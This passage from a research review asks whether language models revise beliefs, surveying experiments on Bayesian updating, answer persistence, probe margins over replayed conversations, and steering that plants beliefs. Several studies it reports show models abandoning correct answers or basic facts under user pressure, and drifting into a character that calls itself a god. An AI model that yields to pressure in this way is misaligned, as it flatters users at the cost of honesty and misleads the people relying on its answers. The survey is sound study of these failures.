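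Belief-R also provides little evidence about persistence. The later question repeats the original premises along with the new one, so a model could answer it correctly without having drawn the earlier conclusion. The test measures whether the model reasons well from the larger set of premises.

In *DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026), a model draws a conclusion from a set of premises, sees a small edit to those premises, and then decides whether its conclusion should stand. In 30 such episodes, Qwen3-1.7B, a very small open model, got two thirds of the initial conclusions right but fewer than half of the revision decisions. When the correct answer changed, it kept its old one 60% of the time. An even smaller model almost always declined to answer. These results show that a model can be better at reasoning from fixed premises than at revising its conclusions, but 30 episodes with tiny models are weak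 evidence about the systems people use.

Other benchmarks test different abilities under similar names. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) describes ReviseQA as a test of revision in logical reasoning over several turns. *BeliefShift* scores how well a model keeps track of a *user's* changing opinions, so a good score doesn't show that the model changed its own. It reports a trade-off like Belief-R's. Models that adapted strongly to the user were more prone to drift, while models that stuck to facts missed legitimate changes of mind.

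### Weighing scientific results

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how capable recent models respond to new information. The researchers built 96,000 training examples from published biological data, along with separate test examples. Each example gives the model a hypothesis, such as that a drug increases the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. The model receives up to 16 results from related experiments and states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The researchers hold back the experiment that tests the hypothesis directly and use its result to score the answer.

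The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, the open model Qwen3-30B and Ibis0, their name for versions of Qwen3 they had trained to give accurate probabilities. On average, every model raised its probability after a supporting result, lowered it after a refuting one and moved little after an inconclusive one. Every model also gave more probability to the correct answer as results accumulated. The direction of the change depended on the content of the result, so a habit of changing the answer whenever new text arrives would not produce this pattern.

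The size of the changes was less impressive, because every model's updates were too large. If a model's updates are the right size, a hypothesis whose odds it raises fourfold should have four times the odds of being true as one in a similar case where the model barely moved. Igoe and colleagues summarise this relationship as a slope, which is 1 if the updates are the right size and below 1 if they are too large. Qwen3 without written reasoning had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. The best Ibis0 model had a slope of 0.89, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell in between.

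Given one true and one false hypothesis, the two commercial models gave the true one the higher probability about three quarters of the time. But their probabilities were generally too low, and their overall accuracy was not significantly better than always answering 50%. The models also disagreed with biologists about which results mattered. They gave too little weight to results from drugs that act the same way as the one in question, and most gave too much to broad summaries that were only indirectly relevant.

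Igoe and colleagues then checked whether the models treated the same evidence consistently. They measured changes in *decibans*, which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. Raising a probability from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by four, a change of about 6 decibans.

To test the effect of order, they placed one convincing result first, fourth, seventh or tenth among nine uninformative ones. A model that ignores order should give the same probability each time. In another test, they reversed the direction of the effect in a supporting result to create an opposing one, then showed the model each result alone and both together. If the supporting result alone raises the odds by 6 decibans and the opposing result alone lowers them by 5, the pair should raise them by 1.

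| Model | Extra effect of a result that comes first (decibans) | Error in combining opposite results (decibans) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no written reasoning | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 2.87 |
| Ibis0, no written reasoning | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −0.03 | 0.26 |

The order effects are small. Even Qwen3's effect of 0.69 decibans would only move a probability of 0.50 to about 0.54, and GPT-5.6 Sol had no detectable effect. The errors in combining results vary much more. An error of 7.54 decibans could move 0.50 to about 0.85, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol's error would move it to between 0.51 and 0.52. More accurate models were not always more consistent. A version of Ibis0 that outputs a number directly made the best forecasts, but it had the largest order effect and a combination error of 4.16 decibans.

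The combination test may be too strict. The two results are identical except for the direction of the effect, so a careful reader who saw both might suspect a mistake and discount them. Adding up the separate effects is right only if neither result changes how much to trust the other. The order test avoids this problem because the evidence never changes.

These tests compare a model's responses to different presentations of the evidence. Even when the supporting result is shown alone and then as part of a pair, the model need not have formed a view before it sees the pair. The results are good evidence that what a model states depends on the content of the evidence and, in the strongest models, hardly at all on its order. They do not show that the model kept an earlier belief and then revised it.

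### Comparing models with Bayes's rule

Researchers can also test a model against its own probabilities. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, ask how far a model's new credences differ from those that Bayes's rule would produce. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) describe the method in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. The model gives its initial probabilities for four hypotheses and the probability of the evidence under each one. The researchers multiply the two figures for each hypothesis and compare the results with the model's actual response to the evidence.

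Some ways of taking in evidence led models to make nearly Bayesian updates, while with others the models seemed to rely on a rule of thumb learned in training. Surprisingly, models often did better on the task when they used the rules of thumb. Chen and colleagues conclude that the probabilities the models give are poor descriptions of the world.

A departure from Bayes's rule does not show that a model ignores evidence. For example, a model's stated probabilities might make closure notices equally common on the websites of museums that open on Mondays and museums that do not. Under Bayes's rule, a notice should then have no effect on its answer. If it answered "closed" because of the notice, it would violate the rule but respond sensibly to the evidence. The violation may show, however, that the model's stated probabilities are not the ones that guide its answers.

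Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that changes in larger models' token probabilities correlated more strongly with the changes that Bayes's rule predicted. But they measured the initial probabilities, the probabilities of the evidence and the final probabilities in separate conversations, so if the believer is a virtual instance, none of the instances in this experiment changed its credence.

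The fit can worsen in longer interactions. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applied the same kind of measure to models playing games with hidden information, and found that the models could update in a roughly Bayesian way, but that their updates became smaller and less Bayesian as the games went on. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also tracks models' probabilities over several turns, which is closer to the museum conversation than comparing separate chats.

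Another requirement is that a Bayesian cannot expect their own credence to rise or fall on average. The museum visitor had a credence of 0.8 that the museum opens on Mondays and expected to find a closure notice with a probability of 0.22. A notice would lower the credence to about 0.18, and finding none would raise it to about 0.97. The average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, equals the original credence:

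0.22 × 0.18 + 0.78 × 0.97 ≈ 0.8

If a model's credences tend to drift in a predictable direction as it receives new data, even data it generated itself, the model violates what mathematicians call the *martingale property*. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models violate this property in experiments with simple artificial data.

Filbry and colleagues tested whether more recent methods fix such failures. They first checked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that guarantee a loss for anyone who accepts them at prices matching their stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes, exactly one of which must happen. It should be willing to pay 60 cents and 50 cents for tickets that each pay $1 if their outcome happens, so it would spend $1.10 and get back $1. The researchers asked for the probabilities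 both in separate chats and within one chat, because a model might be coherent within a conversation but not across conversations.

Filbry and colleagues also created fictional worlds with invented proteins and experiments, so that models could not rely on facts learned in training. They gave each model its initial probabilities and compared its later ones with the correct Bayesian values. Without written reasoning, the models violated Bayes's rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the values exactly in the simpler worlds and stayed consistent over more than ten observations. When they could also run code, they closely approximated values that have no exact formula.

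This is strong evidence about ability, since it means that a failure to follow Bayes's rule may only reflect how the experimenter set up the model. It is weaker evidence about belief, because the models worked from probabilities that the experimenters had given them. A student can similarly solve a probability problem about imaginary proteins without changing their mind about any protein. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) adds that a model can choose as a Bayesian would without doing a Bayesian calculation internally, because many different credences can lead to the same choice.

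### Agreement, role-play and wording

A model's answer may also change because the user wants it to. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) cites experiments by Sharma and colleagues in which chatbots sometimes abandoned correct answers after a user disagreed. Laban and colleagues found that performance fell even when the user merely asked for reassurance, which adds no information about the subject of the question.

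Disagreement is harder to classify because a user's opinion can be evidence. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.8 that a museum is open on Mondays, and the user says they think it is closed. If users say this 30% of the time when a museum is open and 60% of the time when it is closed, Bayes's rule lowers the credence to 0.67, so a fall to 0.2 would be far too large.

*BASIL* (2025) uses this kind of comparison to study agreement with users. It asks a model for its probabilities before and after the new information, then measures how far the final probability is from what it should have been. It explicitly does not assume that the stated probabilities correspond to anything inside the model, so the method can detect excessive agreement but cannot show whether the model changed its belief or only what it told the user.

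Sokol and colleagues tested how models respond to pressure that includes no evidence against their answers. They used five claims: that 2 + 2 = 4, that the Earth is round, that evolution is true, that people landed on the Moon, and that Madrid is the capital of Spain. In AGM terms, these should be deeply entrenched, because giving them up would force changes to many other beliefs. After the model rejected a false alternative, the researchers appealed to friendship and trust, questioned whether a model can know anything, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised its way of arguing.

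A model counted as giving in if it accepted the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment about the true one. The first tests covered eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4. All eight gave in, typically within three to eight turns, and social pressure was enough. The second tests, in February 2026, covered eight successors, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these resisted the social pressure and rejected the premises behind it, even when the user threatened to end the conversation, and gave in only to sceptical arguments or to criticism of how they argued.

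The comparison suggests that resistance to social pressure improved within a few months, but it does not measure how often either group gave in. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded whether the model gave in at least once, and they moved on to harder challenges when the easier ones failed. Their descriptions also conflict on whether a conversation stopped when the model gave in or continued for all 20 turns. They did not test people in the same way, so the study cannot show that people would hold out longer.

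Combining acceptance with suspended judgment also hides an important difference. A general argument that a model's training data may be unreliable is at least some reason to be less certain of everything, but no reason to think that the Earth is flat. A model that suspended judgment may have taken a sceptical argument too seriously, while one that declared the Earth flat adopted a claim that no argument supported. Neither change meets Helton's conditions for rational revision unless the argument justified it.

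Sokol and colleagues argue that the models treated basic facts as contested claims, defending them only as long as they could answer the objections. People are supposed to hold on to such facts even when they cannot answer a clever sceptic. The study gives some support to this reading, but role-play could explain part of the models' behaviour. After accepting that the Earth was flat, GPT-4o described a flat world with a sun like a lamp crossing the ceiling of a room. This description could be an inference from a new belief or a story. The researchers told the models not to treat the claim as hypothetical and excluded replies that openly did so, but they acknowledge that a model might pretend without saying so.

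Models' answers can also depend on how an experimenter presents a question. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) measured how much models' stated probabilities shifted when the surrounding task changed, and found Llama less stable on average than GPT models. It also points out that someone can honestly report incoherent beliefs, so instability or incoherence does not prove that a report is insincere.

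In the museum conversation, an experimenter could distinguish these explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Why the answer might have changed | What to vary | What would support this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The notice gave a reason | Use a notice that confirms Monday opening | The model keeps answering "open" |
| The model was agreeing with the user | Keep the closure notice, but have the user insist that the museum is open | The model goes back to "open" |
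| The model was playing a role | Ask for a real travel plan, outside any story | The plan includes a Monday visit |
| The model was reacting to wording | Ask whether the museum is closed, not whether it is open | The model says "yes" to both questions |

A model may both respond to a notice's content and be too ready to agree with the person who posted it. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that models' confidence responded properly to true evidence but not consistently to other kinds, so experimenters should also test models with irrelevant and unreliable notices.

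### What a reversed answer assumes

Suppose a model says the museum is open, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model then says it is closed. Wu shows that an experimenter must assume a lot to conclude that this reversal is as irrational as it looks.

Wu uses a theory by the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb that connects belief with credence. In this theory, someone believes a claim if and only if their credence in it stays above a threshold of at least one half under every supposition that fits with everything they believe. From this, Wu derives a test with five assumptions:

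1. The first answer expresses a belief.
2. That belief and the model's credences fit Leitgeb's theory.
3. The challenge is evidence that the model considered possible, and it is compatible with everything the model believed.
4. The model revises its credences by conditioning.
5. The later answer faithfully expresses a belief that also fits the theory.

If all five assumptions hold, the later answer cannot express the opposite belief. Under Leitgeb's theory, the credence in the original claim stays above one half after conditioning on the challenge, so the credence in its opposite must be below one half. So if the answer reverses, at least one assumption is false, but only some of the possible failures would be irrational.

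The museum visitor's credence that the museum opens on Mondays would fall from 0.8 to 0.18 on the supposition that there is a closure notice. According to Leitgeb's theory, the visitor can believe that the museum opens on Mondays only if they also believe that there is no such notice. Finding one would contradict that second belief, so assumption 3 fails. The failure is harmless because it is rational for the visitor to reverse their answer.

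The question "Are you sure?" is different because few beliefs rule out someone asking it. If assumption 3 holds and the model still reverses its answer, something else went wrong. The first answer may have been a guess, the second may have been an attempt to please the user, or the model may have had a belief and revised it badly. Wu points out that the experiments on agreement with users do not establish what else the model believed, what it took the challenge to be evidence of, or whether it reported its beliefs faithfully.

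A model can calculate what would follow from a notice without accepting it, so an accurate probability does not settle these questions either. Wu also describes two simple programs that update a probability in the same way and report the same number, but only one uses that number to carry out another task. An experimenter who saw only their reports could not tell the programs apart, so a test of belief should include a decision, such as planning the visit.

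Even a sensible plan would not show how the model reached its new answer. Wu distinguishes a changed internal commitment from a changed conversational role and from a merely recomputed response. A model that had stored the belief that the museum was open and dropped it after reading the notice could produce the same answer and plan as one that worked everything out again from the full text.

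## Is an earlier belief carried forward or worked out again from the text?

A model could reach its second answer about the museum in several ways. In *revision*, it keeps a belief from its first answer and changes it when it reads the notice. In *reconstruction*, it loses the belief, rebuilds it from the transcript and then changes the rebuilt version. In a *fresh judgement*, it reads the question and the notice together and reaches a conclusion without using its first answer.

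The final answer alone can't show whether a model carried an earlier belief forward or worked it out again from the text, because good reasoning gives the same result either way. Suppose a coin lands heads 20 times in 40 tosses and then 12 times in 16 more. A Bayesian who updates after each batch ends with the same credence as one who updates once on all 56 tosses. Experimenters therefore have to interfere with the process by hiding or replacing part of the text, or by altering the model's internal activity, and then check whether the answer changes.

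### Hiding the first answer

With one edit to the transcript, an experimenter can ask a language model the same question again as if for the first time. This usually isn't possible with people, because they remember what they answered a minute ago. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used such edits to measure how much a model's earlier answer affects its next one.

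Their main tests used Gemma 3 12B, which first answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. A second prompt repeated the exchange and added advice from another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. They either left Gemma's first answer in the transcript or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions under every combination.

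On average, Gemma's second answer differed from its first in 13.1% of cases when the first was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. These averages combine very different situations:

| Advice | Changed answers, first answer hidden | Changed answers, first answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 12% (calculated from the averages) | 0% |
| Agrees with the first answer | Near 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees with the first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
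| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

In the baseline case, the second prompt hides Gemma's first answer and offers no advice, so nothing in it gives Gemma a reason to change its answer. Gemma produces the two answers separately, and they sometimes disagree because of randomness in picking tokens and small differences in wording. These disagreements disappeared when the first answer was visible. Gemma's confidence in its original option, calculated from next-token probabilities, was also about 0.21 higher when it could see that answer, although the answer contained no new information about latitude.

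The first answer therefore affects the second, which is evidence against a completely fresh judgement. Kumaran and colleagues tested two simple explanations, and their results count against both. One is that Gemma copies whatever answer is in the transcript. In a task about which of two numbers was even, they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was not just copying. The other explanation is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the weights. But the effect was about as large when the cities were fictional and the prompt listed their latitudes, so that the relevant information was all in the context.

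The effect vanished when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model. Gemma then changed the answer in 33.2% of cases when it could see it and 31.3% when it couldn't. It therefore gave its own past opinion a weight it didn't give another model's, which time-slice rationality rules out. The comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is some reason to discount its answer.

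GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also changed their answers less often when they could see their first answer. For o1-preview, the rate fell from 42.6% to 18.1%. This model reasons at length before it answers, so its first answer may reflect reasoning that is missing from the second prompt. Deferring to that answer might then be sensible.

### Too much weight on contrary advice

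The same experiment shows how far Gemma departed from Bayes's rule. Suppose it has a credence of 0.8 in option b, and an adviser with 70% accuracy chooses option a. An adviser like this would choose a 30% of the time if b were correct and 70% of the time if a were correct. The new credence in b should be

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

By Bayes's rule, the advice should lower the credence in b from 0.8 by about 0.17, which leaves b as the better choice. When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice lowered its confidence on average 2.58 times as far as the rule required. A fall that large would take the credence in b to about 0.37, and Gemma would switch to a. Supporting advice raised its confidence about 1.1 times as far as the rule required, which is close to correct.

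Gemma usually switched to the option chosen by an adviser with 50% accuracy if its own initial confidence was below 0.77, even though such advice is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing. When the adviser had 70% accuracy, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above 0.96.

The researchers took Gemma's starting confidence from the first prompt and its final confidence from a second prompt that hid the answer. Gemma had no access to its earlier judgement, so the ratio of 2.58 compares two judgements, made with and without the advice, and does not measure how badly Gemma revised a belief. The condition with a visible answer is closer to revision, and the ratio there was still 2.0 after the researchers allowed for the boost from seeing the answer.

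Even in that condition, Gemma received its first answer as text in a new prompt, so anything it carried forward could have come from that text.

### Replaying a conversation the model never had

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced entire conversations. They studied Gemma 3 27B, a larger version of the same model, and measured both its internal activity and its answers.

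They gave Gemma yes-or-no questions, supplied each possible answer themselves and recorded the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They used these recordings to train a classifier that gives an answer a high score if its activations look like those for factual answers. Their measure, the *margin*, is the factual answer's score minus the other answer's score. For example, the factual answer to "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" is "No". If "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, the margin is 5. If the scores are swapped, the margin is −5.

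The researchers' first classifier reversed its scores when a user declared that it was "opposite day" and the transcript included a few deliberately false answers. It may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give, whether or not that answer was true. They therefore trained a new classifier that also had to identify the true answers on opposite day.

They then had Gemma process two conversations that it had not written. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, an assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margins for general science questions stayed positive throughout both. The margins for questions about each conversation's topic became negative, and Gemma's answers changed too:

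| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% after either conversation |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The consciousness results depend on treating "no" as the correct answer to questions such as whether the model has subjective experiences, and many philosophers would dispute that answer. The chakra questions are less ambiguous.

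Lampinen and colleagues also held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, repeating the user's side as closely as they could. The margins reversed in a similar way to when Gemma was given a script by a different author. Because the reversal can occur when Gemma didn't write the earlier replies, a negative margin is poor evidence that the model once held the opposite view and gave it up during the conversation.

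### Role-play or belief?

The researchers think the changes fit role-play better than belief. In one script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Someone who had been persuaded would not normally change sides at every turn. The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the assistant criticises its own replies. This moved the margin much of the way back, but it remained negative.

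Stories had a much weaker effect than conversations. When Gemma's context included a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margins for questions about that topic hardly changed. A story about a conscious model with Gemma's name had a somewhat larger effect, though still far smaller than that of the conversations. It therefore matters whether the transcript shows the assistant making a claim as its own or telling a story on request, and reading the claim is not enough to reverse the margin.

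This resembles the difference between believing and supposing, and someone who thinks models have beliefs could cite it as evidence. On that reading, Gemma comes to believe the claims its character makes sincerely and only supposes the ones it knows to be fiction. But the chakra conversation contains no good evidence for its claims, so even if Gemma came to believe them, the change would fail Helton's first condition for rational revision, that it must respond to evidence.

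After a long conversation, a negative margin could mean either that Gemma now treats the claim as true or that the same pattern of activity no longer represents truth for that topic. The stable results for general facts show only that the classifier still works for those facts. The researchers tested few conversations. They also recorded the activations after supplying the answer, so they could not check whether this activity causes Gemma's answers. The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

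### How much evidence a belief is worth

Both experiments measure what a model currently favours, but not how firmly it holds a view. Past evidence should matter most for that firmness. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates the *content* of a belief, meaning what it predicts now, from its *evidential weight*, meaning how many new observations it is worth. Evidential weight is unrelated to the network's weights.

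They use a coin with an unknown bias. For someone who starts out thinking every bias equally likely and then sees k heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

After 1 head in 2 tosses, this is 2/4, or 0.5. After 20 heads in 40 tosses, it is 21/42, also 0.5. The two beliefs have the same content, but they respond differently to another 16 tosses with 12 heads:

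| Earlier evidence | Prediction before | Prediction after 12 heads in 16 more tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 head in 2 tosses | 0.50 | 14/20 = 0.70 |
| 20 heads in 40 tosses | 0.50 | 33/58 ≈ 0.57 |

To measure evidential weight in a model, the researchers give it old evidence with various proportions of heads, add m new tosses, also with various proportions, and fit a straight-line formula to its answers:

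answer = c + a × (old proportion of heads) + S × (new proportion of heads)

Here c is a constant, a measures how strongly the answer still follows the old evidence, and S measures how strongly it follows the new. The evidential weight is then

w = m × (a / S)

If 16 new tosses give a = 0.6 and S = 0.3, the old evidence counts twice as much as the new, so it is worth 32 tosses (w = 32). For an ideal Bayesian who has already seen 64 tosses, a = 64/82 and S = 16/82, which gives w = 64, as it should, since evidence should be worth exactly the number of observations in it.

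### A record and its summary

Li and colleagues presented the same coin tosses in two forms. A *record* lists every toss in order, and a *summary* gives only the number of heads and tails. An ideal Bayesian would make the same prediction about the next toss from either form. The researchers tested nine open models with between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, telling them to answer without writing out any reasoning. They measured each model's belief with two questions, called *readouts*. One asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses, and the other asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

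Both forms should have been worth 64 tosses in every cell of this table, which shows four of the models:

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 56 | 32 | 13 |
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

Across all nine models, a record of 64 tosses counted as between 20 and 53 tosses, and a summary counted as between 9 and 151. Larger models came no closer to 64. The wording of the question also mattered. In Qwen3-32B, a summary counted for five times as much as the corresponding record under one question and slightly less under the other.

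The researchers also compared cases in which a record and a summary had led a model to almost the same estimate. After the same 16 new tosses, the two estimates moved by different amounts in five of the six models they ran on their own computers. The estimate based on the summary moved further in four of these models, and the one based on the record moved further in the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B.

These results are hard to reconcile with a single stored belief that has a definite strength. If the model had formed one when it read the evidence, its answers to both questions should have drawn on it and given similar weights. Li and colleagues propose instead that the models keep no count of the evidence behind a belief, and make a new estimate from the text they can attend to each time they answer. The strength of the belief would then depend on what the model gets from the text, which the form of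 the evidence and the wording of the question both affect.

### Hiding the tosses and planting an answer

The researchers tested this account in Llama-3.1-8B by hiding the first 48 tosses of a 64-toss record from every position after the record. The model had already processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view, so those positions could have held the total if it had been keeping a running tally. But the belief kept 34% of its content, and its evidential weight fell to 29%, from about 14 tosses to about 4, which shows that the model had to go back to the early tosses to use them.

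They also planted a belief with no text behind it. They calculated the average difference in activations between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads, and added it once to the final positions of another record. This technique is called *steering*. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, it changed the model's predictions about as much as a real difference in the records would. The researchers then added 16 new tosses and measured how much of the planted difference remained:

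| Model | Planted belief remaining | Belief from a real record remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | At most 12% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | At most 24% | 43% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, at 16 positions | 40% | 29% |

When the researchers added a passage about a town library instead of new tosses, the planted belief remained in the first two models. New evidence therefore displaced it, rather than the added length of the text, as one would expect if the models went back to a record that didn't support the belief.

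Qwen3.8-27B kept the planted belief at least as well as a real one. It is a hybrid model in which three quarters of the layers are recurrent, and the state these layers keep might preserve a planted belief. But Qwen3.8-27B also differs from the two small models in size and generation, and the researchers could not tell which difference explains the result. The re-reading account may therefore fit ordinary transformers better than hybrids.

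The evidence for that account is behavioural and concerns only coin tosses. Hiding the early tosses reduced content and evidential weight at once, so the test can't rule out that the models store evidential weight separately. The models also carried forward some trace of the past, since a longer record usually counted for more than a short one.

### Writing out the counts

The problem largely disappeared when Li and colleagues let three of the models reason in writing before answering. These models typically stated or counted the old heads and tails, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total. They then gave the 64 tosses about as much weight as 58 to 67 tosses should have, whether the tosses came as a record or a summary.

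The answers followed the written counts rather than the record, even when the counts were wrong. In 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount by Qwen3.8-27B would lead to a different answer, the model gave the answer based on its miscount.

Results for commercial models varied. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6 Sol gave a 64-toss record a weight of 67 to 72 but a summary of that record only 39 to 49. Gemini 4 Argon gave both forms between 58 and 64, although it reasoned before answering on only about 5% of the prompts. Claude Opus 5.5 gave both 66, but its reasoning can't be switched off. Gemini's result shows that a model can weigh evidence well without a visible calculation. The researchers could see only the replies, so they couldn't tell whether Gemini had kept a count or recovered one from the text.

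A note in the museum model's context can therefore serve the same purpose as a stored belief. Suppose the model first answered, "The museum opens on Mondays, according to a guidebook from 2019." When it later receives the closure notice, its context includes both the earlier conclusion and the weak evidence for it. If it had answered only "yes", it would have to work out again how much confidence that answer deserves.

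### An assessment stored before anyone asks for it

Models store some judgements about their own answers. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) asked models trivia questions and then asked how confident they were in their answers. A model might work out its confidence only on request, or it might assess its answer as soon as it is complete and retrieve that assessment later.

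The researchers found an assessment of the answer in Gemma 3 27B at the line break just after it. Information flows only forwards through the text, so at that point the network could not yet have processed the later request for a rating. The researchers copied the activity at this line break from a question where Gemma reported low confidence into one where it reported high confidence. Its stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Copying in the other direction raised it.

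Kumaran and colleagues also blocked attention between certain positions to trace where the rating came from. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the final position to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant position did. Blocking attention from the final position to the line break changed about 21%, so the model was retrieving a stored assessment, at least in part. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, probably because the assessment had also reached positions in between. The researchers think the rating comes mainly from retrieval, but not necessarily from retrieval alone.

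This seems to conflict with the coin experiment, where the computation at later positions had to use the tosses themselves. Both results can be true if a model stores an overall assessment of a finished answer but not a count of the evidence for it. Similarly, people often remember being fairly sure of something after they have forgotten why. The experiments used different models and tasks, so they don't show that one model does both.

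Stated confidence also differs from the token probabilities measured in the 2025 experiment. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) finds that token probabilities track the evidence for an answer and whether it is correct, while stated confidence is closer to a measure of how ready the model is to commit to it. So although a visible first answer raised the token probabilities in that experiment, the model would not necessarily retrieve a higher stored assessment of its answer.

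The text also determines this stored assessment, so software could delete it and compute it again. Models do much worse when the text doesn't determine the state, as in the Hangman experiment. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) told 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then asked, in separate trials, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model had chosen a number each time and answered honestly, its probabilities of saying "yes" would add up to 1. For many models, the total was 0 because they always said "no". But a total near 1 doesn't prove that a model had chosen a number. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.09 with ten numbers to choose from but 2.18 with three.

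In another test by Huang and colleagues, the model had to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. They attribute the failures to the lack of a lasting hidden state. But when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o succeeded in only 27.5% of games, so much of the difficulty must have come from something other than remembering the object.

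### Revision, reconstruction or fresh judgement?

The coin experiment best supports fresh judgement. The models read the old and new tosses together and answered once, so they did not need to form a belief about the old tosses first. The museum conversation may often work the same way. A recent notice on the museum's own website is such strong evidence that the model could answer "closed" without relying on its first answer.

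But the 2025 experiment shows that a model's first answer can affect its second. Someone who thinks the model works out its belief afresh each time can reply that the first answer is just more text for it to consider. Gemma favoured the answer only when it took the answer to be its own, but that may be because it learned in training that speakers in a transcript usually stick to what they have said. This reply is coherent, but it makes the view hard to refute, because any influence from the past could count as another input to a new judgement.

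Reconstruction is most plausible when the service has deleted the cache. Pre-filling then recreates the state the model was in before it read the notice, and the notice changes what the model goes on to say. Reconstruction is even clearer when a model reasons in writing. If it counts the old tosses, writes down the total and then adds the new ones, it has recovered what it should have believed earlier and updated it. In the coin experiment, though, the model may never have held that earlier belief, and so may have been forming it for the first time.

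The best case for revision in the full sense is an ordinary conversation with its cache intact. The network can assess an answer when it finishes writing it, store the assessment and retrieve it later. The assessment is a lasting state with effects, since altering it changes what the model reports. But this does not show that the model weighs contrary evidence against the stored assessment.

People who rely on notes face the same ambiguity. Suppose a historian concludes in January that an undated letter was written in 1910. By June she has forgotten the letter entirely. She opens her file, and a colleague then shows her that the type of paper used for the letter was first made in 1925.

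If the file contains her conclusion and her reasons, she can take up her old view again and then give it up. Most people would probably say that she changed her mind, even though she had to rebuild the belief first. If it contains only photographs of the letter, she has to date the letter again and may never learn that she once dated it differently. If it contains only "1910", she knows what she concluded but not how confident to be in it, much like a model that has an answer without the evidence for it. If someone slipped a forged page into the file, she might defend a view she had never held. Something similar seems to happen to a model when it is given a replayed conversation.

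A critic can object that the historian's old belief may have left traces in her brain, and that she is the same person in June whatever her file contains. A model's weights don't change, so it interprets the transcript the same way each time, but they contain no record that it ever answered this question. The comparison supports calling reconstruction a kind of revision only if the same believer exists before and after.

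Researchers could test the museum case more directly by keeping the transcript fixed and changing only what the model stored when it gave its first answer. They could replace this with the stored activity from a conversation in which the model was much less sure that the museum opens on Mondays. The contrary evidence would have to be weak, such as a stranger's post on a travel forum, because an official notice would lead the model to answer "closed" either way. If the post swayed the altered model more easily than the original, the altered model would be using its earlier assessment. If both models answered the same way, the altered model would probably be working from the text alone.

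## Does retraining or editing a model revise its beliefs?

The persistence objection requires a state that lasts and then changes. A model's weights seem to provide one, since they last from one conversation to the next. Suppose the weights led a model for months to answer that the museum is open on Mondays, and a developer then adjusts them until it answers "closed" in every new chat, with no notice in its context. A revision must also happen because of evidence, and that is harder to show when a developer makes the change.

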